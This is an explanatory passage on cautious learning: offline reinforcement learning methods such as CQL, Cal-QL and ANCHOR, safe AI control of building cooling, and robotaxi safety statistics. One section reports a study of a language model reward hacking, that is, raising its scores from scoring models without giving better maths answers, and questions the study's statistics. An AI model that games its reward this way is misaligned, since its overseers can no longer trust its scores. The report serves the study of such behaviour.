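Some algorithms learn faster because they take less care during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured four constrained methods on the easy tasks. P3O, the fastest on average, gradually increases its penalty for exceeding the safety limit, and it generally exceeded the limit by the most. On the humanoid task, its average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. All four methods were within the limit on that task by the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier.

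## Cautious training on recorded data, then live learning

In offline learning, a program trains a policy from recorded data, such as driving logs or years of pump readings, without new trials, so it can't cause an accident during training. The records act as the learner's prior, and the usual form of caution is to avoid actions that rarely appear in them. Most of the slowdown comes later, when the policy starts to learn from live trials. The learner may then lose skill it already had and need extra trials to regain it.

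### Why missing actions look too good

Most offline methods estimate a value Q for each action in each state. This is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The program starts with rough estimates and repeatedly moves each one towards a target,

target = reward + γ × Q(next state, next action),

where γ is the discount factor. The reward and the next state come from the records, but the next action is the one the learner's own policy would choose, and the records may contain no example of it.

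Suppose a pump's records cover speeds 1 to 5 thoroughly and speeds 6 to 10 not at all, and every speed earns 50. The estimates for speeds 1 to 5 are accurate, but those for the other five are guesses, each equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. There is a 31/32 (97%) chance that at least one guess is too high, in which case the policy picks a speed it wrongly values at 70. That error also enters the targets for earlier states. A live learner would correct its estimate after trying the speed and earning 50, but an offline learner can't try it.

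### How conservative Q-learning works

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a widely used remedy, known as CQL. It trains the estimates to minimise

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)².

All the averages are over states in the records. Minimising the average Q of the policy's actions lowers the values of the actions it currently favours, where overestimates do the most damage. The average for the recorded actions has a minus sign, so minimising the formula raises their values and keeps the penalty from lowering every value. The squared term is the ordinary learning rule, which holds each estimate near its target. The number α sets the strength of the caution, and an α of zero removes it.

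If the program can store a separate value for every action in every state, each update sets

Q = target − α × (policy's share / records' share − 1),

where the shares are how often the policy and the records choose that action in that state. Suppose the policy picks a fast speed half the time, but this speed makes up only 5% of the records. The ratio is 10, so CQL sets its value 9α below the target. The slow speed makes up the other 95%, and its value ends up 0.47α above the target. The policy's average value is then about 4.3α lower than it would be without the penalty.

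Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. The required α gets smaller as records accumulate. A version without the term for recorded actions keeps the estimated value of every action below its true value, but it underestimates more than necessary. In their experiments, CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods.

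CQL penalizes actions that are missing from the data, whether or not they are hazardous. Its formula contains no safety limit and no separate measure of harm. If operators never ran the pump at speed 7 because that speed cracks the casing, the penalty usefully steers the policy away from it. The penalty is just as large if speed 7 is harmless and nobody thought to try it. If operators often ran the pump at a profitable speed that slowly ruins the casing, CQL pushes that speed's value up, unless the recorded reward already includes the damage.

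### What good coverage is worth

Coverage means how well the records represent the actions a good policy would take. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) measures it for a policy π with a number C that satisfies

ρ(s) / μ(s, π(s)) ≤ C for every state s.

Here ρ(s) is how often the learner will meet state s, and μ(s, π(s)) is how often that state appears in the records together with π's action. If the operators always followed π in the same mix of situations, C can be 1. If they took π's action in only a tenth of cases, C is 10.

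One step of the proof bounds the loss from good actions that never appear in the data. If there are N independent records, the chance that all of them miss π's action in state s is (1 − μ)ᴺ. Multiplying this by ρ(s), which is at most Cμ, and adding up over S states gives a loss of at most

4SC / (9N),

if a single wrong action loses at most 1. With 100 states and 10,000 records, the bound is 0.0044 when C is 1 and 0.044 when C is 10. When C is 1,000, it is 4.4, which is more than the learner could possibly lose, so it guarantees nothing.

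C depends only on the good policy's actions, so the records don't have to include bad ones. A pump operator with a record of safe running can supply useful data without ever having damaged a pump. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) gives a guarantee without requiring any particular coverage. It proves that, when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, a pessimistic learner does about as well as any method could with the same data, apart from factors that depend on the problem's size and length, though the resulting policy may still be poor if the data are poor.

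Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether such results make pessimism the best choice. They study a bandit problem in which the learner has nᵢ records of each option i and makes one final choice. It picks the option with the highest

average recorded reward + α / √nᵢ.

This α is a different parameter from CQL's α. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic because it lowers the estimated value of options with few records, and a positive α makes the rule optimistic. Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all have nearly the same worst-case regret, provided α isn't too far from zero.

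Suppose individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1. Option A averages 0.6 over 10,000 records, and option B averages 0.5 over four. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.58 for A and −0.5 for B, so a pessimist picks A. Adding two gives 0.62 and 1.5, so an optimist picks B. Four records are too few to tell whether B's true average is 0.9, in which case the pessimist loses 0.3, or 0.2, in which case the optimist loses 0.4.

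The better rule depends on who produced the records. Pessimism works well if at least one good option has many records, as it would if the operators were skilled. Optimism needs many records of every option that is worse than some good one, which is a harder condition to meet, especially when there are many options. If a randomly chosen five of ten options have plentiful records and the rest have one each, pessimism has the better regret bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, one of them well recorded, that minimum falls to 50%. In simulations with 100 options, Xiao and colleagues found some examples in which pessimism did better and others in which optimism did.

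Their analysis assumes that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a wrong guess about a rarely recorded option can lose at most 1. If the option might destroy the machine, the optimistic rule could lose far more than the pessimistic one, and the two would no longer be equally good in the worst case.

### How a learner loses its skill

Pessimism in offline training can slow the live learning that follows. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that a policy trained offline with CQL often gets worse when live learning begins and then needs many live trials to recover.

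An invented example shows how this happens. The pump's trained setting yields a reward of 80, but CQL has pushed its estimated value down to 20. During live learning, the learner tries a new setting that yields 50. Because 50 is more than 20, it switches, and its reward falls from 80 to 50. It switches back only after more trials of the old setting have raised that setting's estimate above 50. If it has used the new setting 100 times by then, it has lost 3,000 units of reward. The low estimate did no harm offline because the estimates for the alternatives were even lower.

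Nakamoto and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated robot that picks up objects. At the end of offline training, CQL's values were far below the rewards the robot earned. When live learning began, the values jumped and the success rate dropped. The success rate recovered as the values reached a realistic level.

Their correction changes one line of the program. In CQL's penalty, it replaces the average Q of the policy's actions with the average of

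max(Q, V_ref),

where V_ref is what a reference policy earns from the same state. Nakamoto and colleagues use the policy that produced the records, because its earnings can be read off the data. Once Q is below V_ref, the maximum equals V_ref and no longer depends on Q, so the penalty stops pushing Q down. If the pump's operators earned 60, the trained setting's value stays at about 60 or above, and a new setting that earns 50 no longer looks better. A new setting that earns 70 could still displace the trained one, so the correction protects only against actions worse than the recorded policy.

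Nakamoto and colleagues call values "calibrated" if the estimated value of the learned policy is at least the reference policy's true value in every recorded state. The word usually concerns how often predictions prove correct. In their sense, an estimate of 60 for a setting that earns 80 is 20 too low but still calibrated if the reference policy's true value is 60 or less.

Cal-QL was tested on 11 simulated tasks, including a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot arm in a kitchen and a five-fingered hand. The table gives average scores out of 100. Regret is the average shortfall during live learning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

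| Method | Score before live learning | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, with the penalty removed for live learning | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary learner with access to the records | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary learner starting from nothing | – | 4 | 0.96 |

Despite its early losses, CQL learned far more than the ordinary learners in the same number of live steps. Pessimism in offline training therefore saved many more trials than it wasted. The gap between CQL and Cal-QL shows how much of the remaining regret came from unnecessarily low values. On one task, turning a pen with the hand, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 during live learning, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99.

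Correcting excessive pessimism matters most when the records are narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues compared two sets of maze data, one with varied routes and one in which a scripted controller always went from the same start to the same goal. With the varied data, CQL and Cal-QL performed about equally well. With the narrow data, CQL's performance dropped when live learning began and never recovered, while Cal-QL kept improving.

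None of these tasks had a safety limit, so the early drop measures only lost reward. On a real machine, a similar drop could also mean accidents, because a robot that has lost its ability to walk may fall over.

### Staying close to the trained policy

Cal-QL continues to train on the old records during live learning. Two methods from 2025 stop using them once live learning begins. Warm-start RL (WSRL) first runs the trained policy unchanged to collect some live data, then switches to an ordinary learning algorithm. Policy-only fine-tuning (PORL) keeps the trained policy but discards the old value estimates and learns new ones from live data.

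In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) compared these methods and one of their own on six simulated robot tasks. None of the learners could use the old records during live learning. In the table, the early drop is the fall from a learner's initial success rate to its lowest point in the first 100,000 live steps.

| Method | Initial success | Early drop, in percentage points | Success after 400,000 steps |
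|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 | 95.7% |
| WSRL | 45.0% | 36.7 | 84.2% |
| PORL | 48.8% | 47.3 | 79.2% |
| Cal-QL | 44.3% | 34.5 | 69.2% |
| CQL | 41.3% | 38.5 | 61.7% |

PORL at some point lost nearly all its skill, and Cal-QL lost more than three quarters. The test put Cal-QL at a disadvantage by removing the old records, which it normally keeps. In a separate comparison using CQL, Cho and colleagues found that removing the records was often enough by itself to cause a sharp early drop in skill.

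ANCHOR controls how quickly the policy itself can change. In live learning, its policy maximises

average Q of its actions − β × (difference from the trained policy).

The difference is measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when both policies give each action the same probability and grows as their choices diverge. The weight β falls steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps, depending on the task. ANCHOR also reduces CQL's penalty, and removes it completely in four of the six tasks.

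For a single state, the policy that maximises this formula gives each action a probability proportional to

(its probability under the trained policy) × exp(Q/β).

Suppose the trained policy picks a good action 90% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time, and a faulty new estimate puts the poor action ahead by 1. With β at 1, the learner still picks the good action 77% of the time. With β at 0.2, it does so only 6% of the time. A strong anchor gives the learner time to correct its estimates before it acts on them.

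Cho and colleagues also tried keeping the value estimates, rather than the policy, close to their starting point. The estimates then changed more slowly, but the early drop persisted. Values that are too low may therefore explain only part of the loss of skill, and realistic values may not be enough to prevent it.

Caution that helps at the start can hold the learner back later. When Cho and colleagues kept CQL's full penalty throughout live learning, final success was lowest on two of the three tasks compared. Keeping the anchor at full strength also limited the final result on some tasks. This seems to conflict with Nakamoto and colleagues' finding that CQL did much worse when they removed its penalty. The results may differ because Cho and colleagues' learners used ten value estimates and took the lower of two chosen at random, which is itself a mild form of pessimism.

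Anchoring helps only if the trained policy is good enough to keep. In Cho and colleagues' regret bound, the anchored phase adds its length multiplied by the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy, plus a term for drifting away from the trained policy. ANCHOR did not improve final performance in two further tests, one with a trained policy that almost never succeeded and one in a larger maze.

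ANCHOR's results also leave out the trials used to tune it. For each task, Cho and colleagues picked the best of up to 18 combinations of settings. On a real robot, each combination would need its own live run, and some of those runs might suffer the early collapse that ANCHOR is meant to prevent. Cho and colleagues did not test ANCHOR under hard safety limits or in surroundings that keep changing.

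### When the live task differs from the records

Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL only on live tasks that matched the offline ones. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines live tasks that differ from the offline ones. Its method trains a range of policies inside a model learned from the records, from the most optimistic, which maximises the reward the model predicts, to the most pessimistic, which stays where the model is most certain.

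In one experiment, an optimistic policy and a pessimistic one each trained for another 100,000 live steps. Some runs used the original task, and others used a changed one with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different rewards. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert.

| Robot and records | Same task, optimistic | Same task, pessimistic | Changed task, optimistic | Changed task, pessimistic |
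|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, random actions | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| Runner, a learner's training history | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random actions | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, a learner's training history | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The pessimistic policy did better than the optimistic one in all four settings when the task stayed the same and worse in all four when it changed, though one of these was nearly a tie. This is probably because pessimism keeps a policy close to what worked in the old data. Once gravity and friction change, the model's uncertainty estimates rest on a wrong prior, so staying where uncertainty is low no longer helps.

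The table covers only four settings, and optimism does not explain all the results. The optimistic policies scored higher on average on the changed task than on the original, even though the changes were meant to make it harder. The results show that an optimistic policy can adapt faster, but because the experiment had no safety limit, they do not show how many dangerous actions the policy would take while adapting.

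The paper's own method, HiP3, trains 100 policies offline, keeps the five that do best in a short live test, and uses a bandit algorithm to pick one of them at each step. This avoids choosing between optimism and pessimism in advance. Across 12 sets of records, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones, compared with 65.7 and 44.3 for Cal-QL. A learner that started without records and built a model of its surroundings averaged 71.9 and 59.4, so its lead over Cal-QL grew from about 6 points to 15 when the task changed. Old records can thus lose much of their advantage, although the two learners also differ in other ways.

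The short live test runs each of the 100 policies for up to 500 steps. The paper's budget of 100,000 steps excludes these test steps, which could total 50,000. On a real machine, the test would also mean running every optimistic policy once. Ranking the policies from the old records avoids the live test, and it lowered the average only from 82.1 to 78.4 in four changed settings.

HiP3 still lost skill at the start of live learning. In 24 runs, it took a median of 12,000 steps, and at most 38,000, to return to its initial level. Its developers suggest keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period, much as Wendl and colleagues did for their car with a policy trained on recorded driving.

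### A related claim about language models

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that cautious offline training can also backfire in a language model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A setting called β (unrelated to ANCHOR's β) controlled how closely the model had to stay to its original behaviour. They then trained it further on school mathematics problems, using scores from three smaller models as the reward. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores without giving better answers.

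The more conservative the offline training, the more reward hacking they measured. The damage was 31.1 with β at 0.31, 43.0 with β at 1.00, and 145.8 with β at 2.38. However, they compared only these three settings, and three unrelated numbers would fall in this order one time in six. Their fitted curve, which puts the best β at about 1.08, passes exactly through all three points because it has three adjustable parameters.

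The measure of damage is also doubtful. It subtracts the share of correct answers from the score, each taken relative to its starting level, and adds up only the positive differences. Most differences were negative, which is the opposite of what reward hacking would produce. With the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, which implies that the measure divided by a starting value close to zero.

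Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's answers less varied, and that further training then finds flaws in the scoring models more quickly. But word choices were almost equally varied in all three cases, and their own proof implies that variety should increase with β. β also controlled how strongly live training restrained the model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cautious offline training from that of cautious live training.

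## Data-centre cooling and robotaxis: caution in business

A company that learns cautiously has to pay for the extra time, and sometimes loses customers to bolder rivals. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind could be cautious cheaply when they taught software to run cooling systems, because each site already had a working controller to fall back on. Caution was much harder with driverless taxis. Waymo spent over a decade preparing and now leads the American industry, while its rival Cruise never recovered from a single crash. Caution may have helped Waymo survive, but so did money, and their effects are hard to separate.

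### Cooling with the old controller on standby

Google (2016) announced that DeepMind's machine learning had reduced the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. Human operators then carried out the software's recommendations. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the next step in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, when the software controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and chose the one that would use the least energy within the safety limits.

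Eight mechanisms kept the system safe. For example, the software discarded any action with uncertain effects, and a local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could take over at any time, returning the cooling to the existing rules. The designers also confined the software to a narrow range of operating conditions, accepting smaller energy savings in return for reliability.

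The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the training examples increased from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. If 30% was achievable from the start and the savings rose steadily, the slow start wasted about 0.09 × 9 = 0.8 months' worth of cooling energy at the old rate. That is a small loss, although it leaves out whatever a wider operating range would have saved. The figures also compare the software with past performance, not with another controller running at the same time. Some of the improvement may have come from the weather, especially since the software learned to take advantage of cold winters.

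*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer comparison. The researchers worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to test similar software on a university campus and in a complex of shops, flats and restaurants. The software and the existing controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. Cooling used about 9% less energy under the software on the campus and 13% less in the commercial complex.

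The new controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings, such as water temperatures. It could guarantee that its settings stayed within their limits, but it had to predict whether an action would push a reading out of range. It therefore predicted pessimistically and discarded any action that might break a limit. The readings stayed within their limits about as often as under the existing controller, which also broke some limits at times.

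The software's prior came from less than a year of records, which were safe but uninformative. The existing controller followed fixed rules and kept many settings constant, so neural networks trained on its records could predict energy use well without using the settings. This is the coverage problem from offline learning. Luo and colleagues eventually trained the software only on data from its own days in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. Each day in control added only about 300 examples, and building managers expected the software to match the old controller within a few weeks.

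Some of the caution was a mistake. The building managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and some limits conflicted, which left the software with no permitted action. Other limits barred the software from useful actions that the old controller was taking. The engineers found these errors partly by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

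*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the software handed control back to the old rules when it found no safe action. The building stayed cool, and the owner lost only some energy savings. The old controller, already tested by years of use, served as a fallback policy like those used by the learning robots. A rise in temperature can also be detected before it becomes dangerous.

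There is less evidence since then about commercial success. The survey counts the Trane work as two field trials, not a lasting rollout. In August 2026, Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reported that data centres increasingly used AI to control cooling, with double-digit savings, but warned that the figures were hard to compare and might not predict savings at other sites.

### Three ways of learning to drive

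Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. At first, trained drivers sat at the wheel, ready to take over. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, reports that Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode by the end of 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. By January 2020 the total had reached 20 million miles, most of them supervised. That October, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix, in an area with wide roads and good weather.

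Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, concentrated on the crowded streets of San Francisco. It began driverless tests there in late 2020 and started charging passengers for driverless rides in June 2022.

Tesla's customers use its driving software in their own cars and have to take over when it makes a mistake. This lets Tesla collect data from far more cars than its rivals without paying safety drivers, but its customers and other road users bear much of the risk. When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in each car to monitor the driving.

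The table shows how many miles each company's taxis had driven without such an employee. Waymo's figures come from Waymo (2023), The Verge, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and Waymo (2026). The last figure is an estimate that adds 50 million miles a quarter, the pace reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

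| Date | Waymo | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million | 1 million | None |
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million | About 5 million | None |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million | Driverless service suspended | None |
| September 2025 | 127 million | Closed | Employees still in the taxis |
| March 2026 | 220 million | Closed | No figure |
| September 2026 | About 320 million | Closed | Over 1 million |

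Waymo and Cruise reached a million driverless miles at about the same time, and Waymo drove more driverless miles than Cruise in 2023. Waymo was therefore cautious mainly in how long it prepared and which roads it chose. By June 2024, it had driven 15.4 million of its 22.2 million driverless miles in Phoenix.

### The crash that ended Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

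Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

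Cruise told the federal road safety regulator that, without a software change, a similar response with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, Cruise had between a 61% and a 95% chance of driving its first 5 million miles without encountering the problem.

### Where Waymo and Tesla stand

By September 2026, Waymo served the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 3,600 cars in its ten largest markets (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In late October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

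This growth does not show that Waymo makes money. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counted 1.53 million driverless rides in the California regulator's records for September, the most in any month so far. But the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles. Waymo has also needed a lot of outside money. Hawkins, a transportation editor at The Verge, reported that it was seeking more than $15 billion from investors.

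Tesla started later and remains much smaller. In August 2026, Bonk described its move away from human monitors as slow (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). In early September, Tesla said its taxis had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). Yet later that month, Lambert reported that its active fleet in Austin had since fallen back to eight vehicles (*Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, 2026).

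On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised miles and testing. Tesla planned to start service in Miami on 10 December.

### How many miles a rare hazard takes

If a hazard occurs at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of meeting none in n miles is about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is 3.0, so a fleet that has had no such event needs about

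n = 3 / r

miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below r. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. More demanding tests need many more miles.

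| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, after no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals this one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than this, with an 80% chance of proving it if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

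The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. The calculation also assumes that the cars, their software and the driving conditions stay the same. A software update may remove one hazard and introduce another, and miles driven with the old version are then weaker evidence about the new one.

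The problem was familiar in aviation long before robotaxis. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that RAND's calculation ignored two aerospace studies from almost 25 years earlier.

Tesla's early robotaxi results show how little an accident-free start can establish. In July 2026, its head of AI said that the taxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, the true rate of such incidents could still be as high as 790 per 100 million miles, about four times the rate of reported crashes in RAND's figures for human drivers. A fleet that crashed as often as those drivers would have a 49% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a reported crash.

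Waymo has much stronger evidence. Its analysis of its first 220 million driverless miles found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its online safety hub lists a difference of 47 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 50. A count of 3 could easily come from a true average of 5 or 6, but an average above 7.8 is unlikely at the 95% level, so the reduction is at least 84% if the benchmark of 50 is right.

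These figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and evidence about deaths alone accumulates much more slowly. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment clearly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) objects that a hundred million miles are too few to trust the trend. Slotkin's comparison is reasonable for serious injuries, where the difference is far too large to be chance, but a hundred million miles are too few to trust the trend in deaths.

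Even for deaths, billions of miles may not be necessary if the cars are much safer than human drivers. RAND's figure of 11 billion assumes they are 20% safer. If they were 80% safer, they would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed up to two deaths in about 578 million miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that total in early 2028.

The benchmark is open to dispute. Waymo produced the analysis, and Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider its data incomplete. Human crash rates also depend on the roads, the weather and how many minor crashes people report.

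### What can replace miles on the road

A developer can start with some evidence about how safe its cars are. Waymo's other evidence includes reconstructions of fatal crashes, used to examine how its software would have behaved, and tests of how well its cars avoid collisions. In an afternoon, such tests can repeat a situation that a car might meet once in 10 million miles.

Suppose an analyst treats the simulations as equivalent to 200 million miles without a death. Another 75 million miles on the road would then complete the 275 million. But if the simulator leaves out some hazard, it is a wrong prior, and its 200 million miles are no evidence about that hazard. The 75 million real miles alone can only show that the hazard causes fewer than 4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost four times human drivers' rate for all causes combined.

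Cruise's crash involved a hazard of this kind. It was much harder to foresee a pedestrian trapped under the car than to deal with the possibility once engineers had thought of it, because they could then simulate it as often as they liked and program the car to stay still.

Minor crashes are more common than deaths and can act as a warning. In RAND's figures for human drivers, there are about 174 reported crashes for each death. If this ratio also held for driverless cars, a developer could estimate their death rate to within about 20% by counting crashes over 51 million miles, whereas counting deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. But the ratio can change. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers, and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. Scaling down from all injury crashes would have predicted three times as many serious ones as occurred. In another fleet,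 the error might go the other way, with few minor crashes but more deaths than they would predict.

Supervised driving also provides evidence, because engineers can work out what the car would have done if the human had not taken over. It does not directly measure how safe the software is alone, since crash rates also depend on whether drivers stay alert or trust the software too much. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, used federal records to count airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. It found 414 away from highways between January and September 2026, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. According to the newsletter, crashes rose faster than miles driven. Part of the increase may come from harder roads, because the share of miles driven away from highways, where driving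 is more complex, rose from 36% to 42%.

Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects as an intermediate step, because some uncertainty will remain whatever tests a developer runs. A small fleet limits the harm while it gathers evidence. Even if its death rate were ten times that of human drivers, the expected number of deaths in a million miles would be only about 0.1. The company is less well protected than the public, because one bad crash may put it out of business.

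### The argument that waiting costs lives

Nidhi Kalra had shown how hard it is to prove that driverless cars are safe, and in another RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), she and David Groves argued against waiting for proof that they are nearly perfect. Crashes with human drivers killed more than 37,000 people in the United States in 2016, and such deaths continue while cautious developers keep testing. Delay may therefore lead to more deaths than the early crashes of an imperfect system would.

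Kalra and Groves compared policies in 500 possible futures. One policy allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while stricter ones require them to be 75% or 90% safer. The 10% policy saved more lives in the long run in every future, and in the short run in most of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios:

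| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety compared with human drivers at that point | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Driverless share of miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Faster learning explains only part of the difference of 520,000 lives. The early cars become 90% safer at most five years before the late ones, but people start using them 20 years sooner. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replacing human drivers earlier.

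These results depend on what the researchers put into the model. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how quickly driverless cars will improve or spread. The user supplies those figures, along with the growth in traffic and the future safety of ordinary cars. Early introduction was better in the long run in every combination the researchers tried, but the result could be different if early cars improved very slowly or if a serious flaw affected the whole fleet at once.

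Another risk is a public backlash against a single crash, which Kalra warned could bring the industry to a halt. Even if early introduction had some chance of causing a backlash that wiped out all its benefits, and late introduction had none, early introduction would still save more lives on average in the two scenarios above as long as that chance was below 47%. The report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), concludes that a requirement somewhere between 10% better and nearly perfect may save the most lives. RAND's earlier article *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) went further and considered allowing cars slightly less safe than human drivers, since they might then improve faster.

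A regulator would also struggle to apply the 10% standard. The formula in *Driving to Safety* implies that a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it from deaths alone. Admitting cars at that point therefore means relying on simulations, minor crashes and other indirect evidence, which could be wrong. RAND's article acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given standard. It also discloses that Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the research.

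Fewer deaths overall may not be enough for the public or the law. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing total harm is only the starting point for deciding whether a self-driving car is acceptable. Cruise's crash supports him to some extent, since much of the anger was about what the car did after the collision and what the company told officials.

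### Why Waymo survived

Capital may explain these outcomes as much as caution does, because a company that learns slowly needs investors who are willing to wait. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, could pay for more than a decade of testing with hardly any income from passengers. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no accident comparable to Cruise's but closed in 2022 because its owners stopped funding it.

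The companies also used different technology. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and laser sensors and rely on detailed maps, while Tesla's rely mainly on cameras. If Waymo's sensors detect hazards better, its safety record might have been good even with less preparation. But the long preparation may have given Waymo time to improve the sensors.

Regulation contributed to Cruise's failure, but the regulator objected to the company's conduct as well as its cars. Prompt and full disclosure might have shortened the suspension. Cruise's failure is therefore only partly evidence against fast learning.

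Luck mattered too. The crash began with a human driver, and the pedestrian happened to land in front of a Cruise car. If Waymo's software had contained the same flaw, and it caused accidents at the rate Cruise estimated, Waymo would have had between a 7% and a 51% chance of a similar accident in the 7.1 million driverless miles it had covered by late 2023. Waymo may have had no such flaw, but the absence of a similar accident by then does not prove that.

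The three companies differed in all these ways, so nobody can isolate the effect of caution. Tesla's case is the least informative because it can pay for its robotaxis by selling cars, whether or not the taxis succeed.

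## Competition among AI developers and the cautious firm

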